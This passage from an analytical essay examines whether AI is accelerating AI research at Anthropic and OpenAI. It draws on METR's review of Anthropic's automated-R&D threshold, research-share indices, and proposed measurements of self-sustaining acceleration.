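Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safety measures the company plans to take as AI becomes more capable, gives it its own reason to measure acceleration. The policy sets a threshold for automated research. Zinner explains that Anthropic can reach it either by building a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or by observing or expecting as much progress in one year as it would make in two at the baseline pace.

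To meet the second test, the new pace has to be twice what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the increase, and likely that continuing the trend would accelerate progress further. The policy states that doubling researchers' productivity isn't the same as doubling progress.

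Anthropic's public risk report in August said that leading indicators showed acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

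In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty, so a forecaster shouldn't read much into which side of the threshold Anthropic reported. METR's stronger criticism was that the public report understated the acceleration overall, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes.

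On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model, while the filing is about the pace of progress across models.

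Allowing for expectations makes sense in a safety policy, because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind them is finished. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it hadn't noticed a significant acceleration until afterwards. But the determination adds little evidence for a forecast, because Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's assessment. The filing also isn't independent confirmation of METR's figure, since the two rely partly on the same internal data.

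When METR's assessment came out on 5 November, McCandlish promised a report within weeks containing Anthropic's own analysis of its speed and its position relative to the threshold. The filing five days later gave the conclusion without that analysis and said more reports would follow. As of 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

### How much research AI leads

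Companies also measure how much of their research AI does, which could give earlier warning than benchmark scores. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research by August, according to the company's index, with people still supervising. Mowshowitz reports that if the trend continues, Benjamin Todd projects that Claude will lead most of the research by mid-2027, and that the research could plausibly be nearly fully automated by the end of that year.

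The index has some serious weaknesses as a measure of acceleration. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the index measures AI's share of the work rather than its share of the progress. Even if the 26% were a share of research time before AI, and AI now did that part instantly, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Most of the measured acceleration therefore probably comes from AI helping people with work they still lead. Anthropic's staff told METR the same thing, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work will soon contribute more.

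In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. But Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The announcement therefore shows that AI can contribute to longer research tasks, but not that it can reliably finish them alone. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

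This also helps explain why Naam read OpenAI's records so differently. The 15-minute limit he found applies to tasks that AI completes without human help 80% of the time. A system that needs one correction during a six-hour task fails by this standard, even if it saves a researcher most of a day. Naam's reading is good evidence against rapid progress towards full automation at OpenAI, but weak evidence about how much AI assistance has sped up research. METR's assessment also covers a different company, and OpenAI hasn't published a comparable outside study of its overall pace.

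### Why a doubling need not keep going

METR's main measurement can't distinguish a one-time increase in pace from progress that keeps getting faster. It fits two straight lines to the data, which assumes the pace was steady before October 2025 and steady again afterwards. If the pace had risen gradually throughout the year, the second line would only show its average. METR thinks some growth rates may have risen further recently, but its public estimate of 1.9 doesn't measure this.

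Suppose Anthropic's pace doubles and then either stays there, rises by 20% every six months, or falls by 15% every six months. The table gives total progress since the doubling, in years of progress at the old pace.

| Time since the doubling | Steady | Rising | Falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 12 months | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 18 months | 3.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| 24 months | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.2 |

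After a year, all three results are well within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After two years, the rising case is about 70% ahead of the falling one, and the difference should be clear. Before then, rising estimates could easily mislead. Anthropic's published figure rose from at least 1.5 in September to 1.7 with Haiku 5.5, and METR then got 1.9, but each estimate also used more data than the last.

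Even a steadily rising pace wouldn't prove that the acceleration was self-sustaining, because Anthropic's outside inputs, such as compute, are growing too. Suppose software progress rises from 3.5 to 5 times its old pace over the next year, a gain of about 43%. If Anthropic's experiment compute quadruples in that time, Greenblatt's rule implies the extra compute alone would raise research effort by almost 90%. That would be enough to explain the gain unless ideas had become much harder to find. In that case, the acceleration might stop once Anthropic could no longer buy chips as quickly.

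Whether acceleration sustains itself depends on how much each further gain in capability adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 9% per ECI point, below the threshold of 15%. A doubling over a year can't confirm or rule out this estimate on its own, because it could come from a few recent points with a large effect each or from many points with a small effect each. Only a large effect per point would suggest that the loop is now strong enough to sustain itself.

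### Measurements that would settle more

The most direct evidence would come from measuring the growth of algorithmic efficiency, staff, experiment compute and the compute used to run AI researchers over several successive periods. If efficiency growth kept accelerating while the other inputs grew no faster than before, the software loop would be the most likely explanation. Holding the inputs constant for one research group would be a stronger test. METR had access to Anthropic's records of efficiency and to many of the inputs, so it could get much of this evidence by repeating its assessment after six or twelve months with the same method.

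A company could also measure how much each new model adds by randomly assigning teams either the new model or the previous one, with the same staff and compute, and comparing how much they improve a training method. Dividing the extra improvement from the new model by the difference in capability would give the return per ECI point. If the return rose over several generations of models and stayed above the threshold, that would be good reason to expect self-sustaining acceleration.

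Anthropic may have made something similar possible. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the company said on 30 November it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Comparing researchers' progress before and after they switch models would give repeated estimates of each model's value. Two weeks is too short to judge most research, so varying the wait between teams at random would be more informative. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company can see whether it keeps to the rule.

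Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Anyone measuring the speed-up later has to allow for this delay, or they might mistake it for diminishing returns. If it set all of the company's progress back six weeks, a true speed-up of 2 over the year would be measured as about 1.8. The real effect is probably smaller, since other work can continue during the delay.

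Benchmarks cover mostly well-specified tasks, so forecasters also need evidence from outside the companies. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, an August 2026 note for METR by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, examines public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models have raised the rate. These records cover results that people value, but they are harder to interpret than benchmark scores. A burst of discoveries may mean only that AI has worked through a backlog of easy problems, or that more people are looking. A lasting rise in the rate of important algorithmic discoveries would be much more relevant to takeoff than a rise in the number of software flaws found, because only better algorithms feed directly back into AI research.
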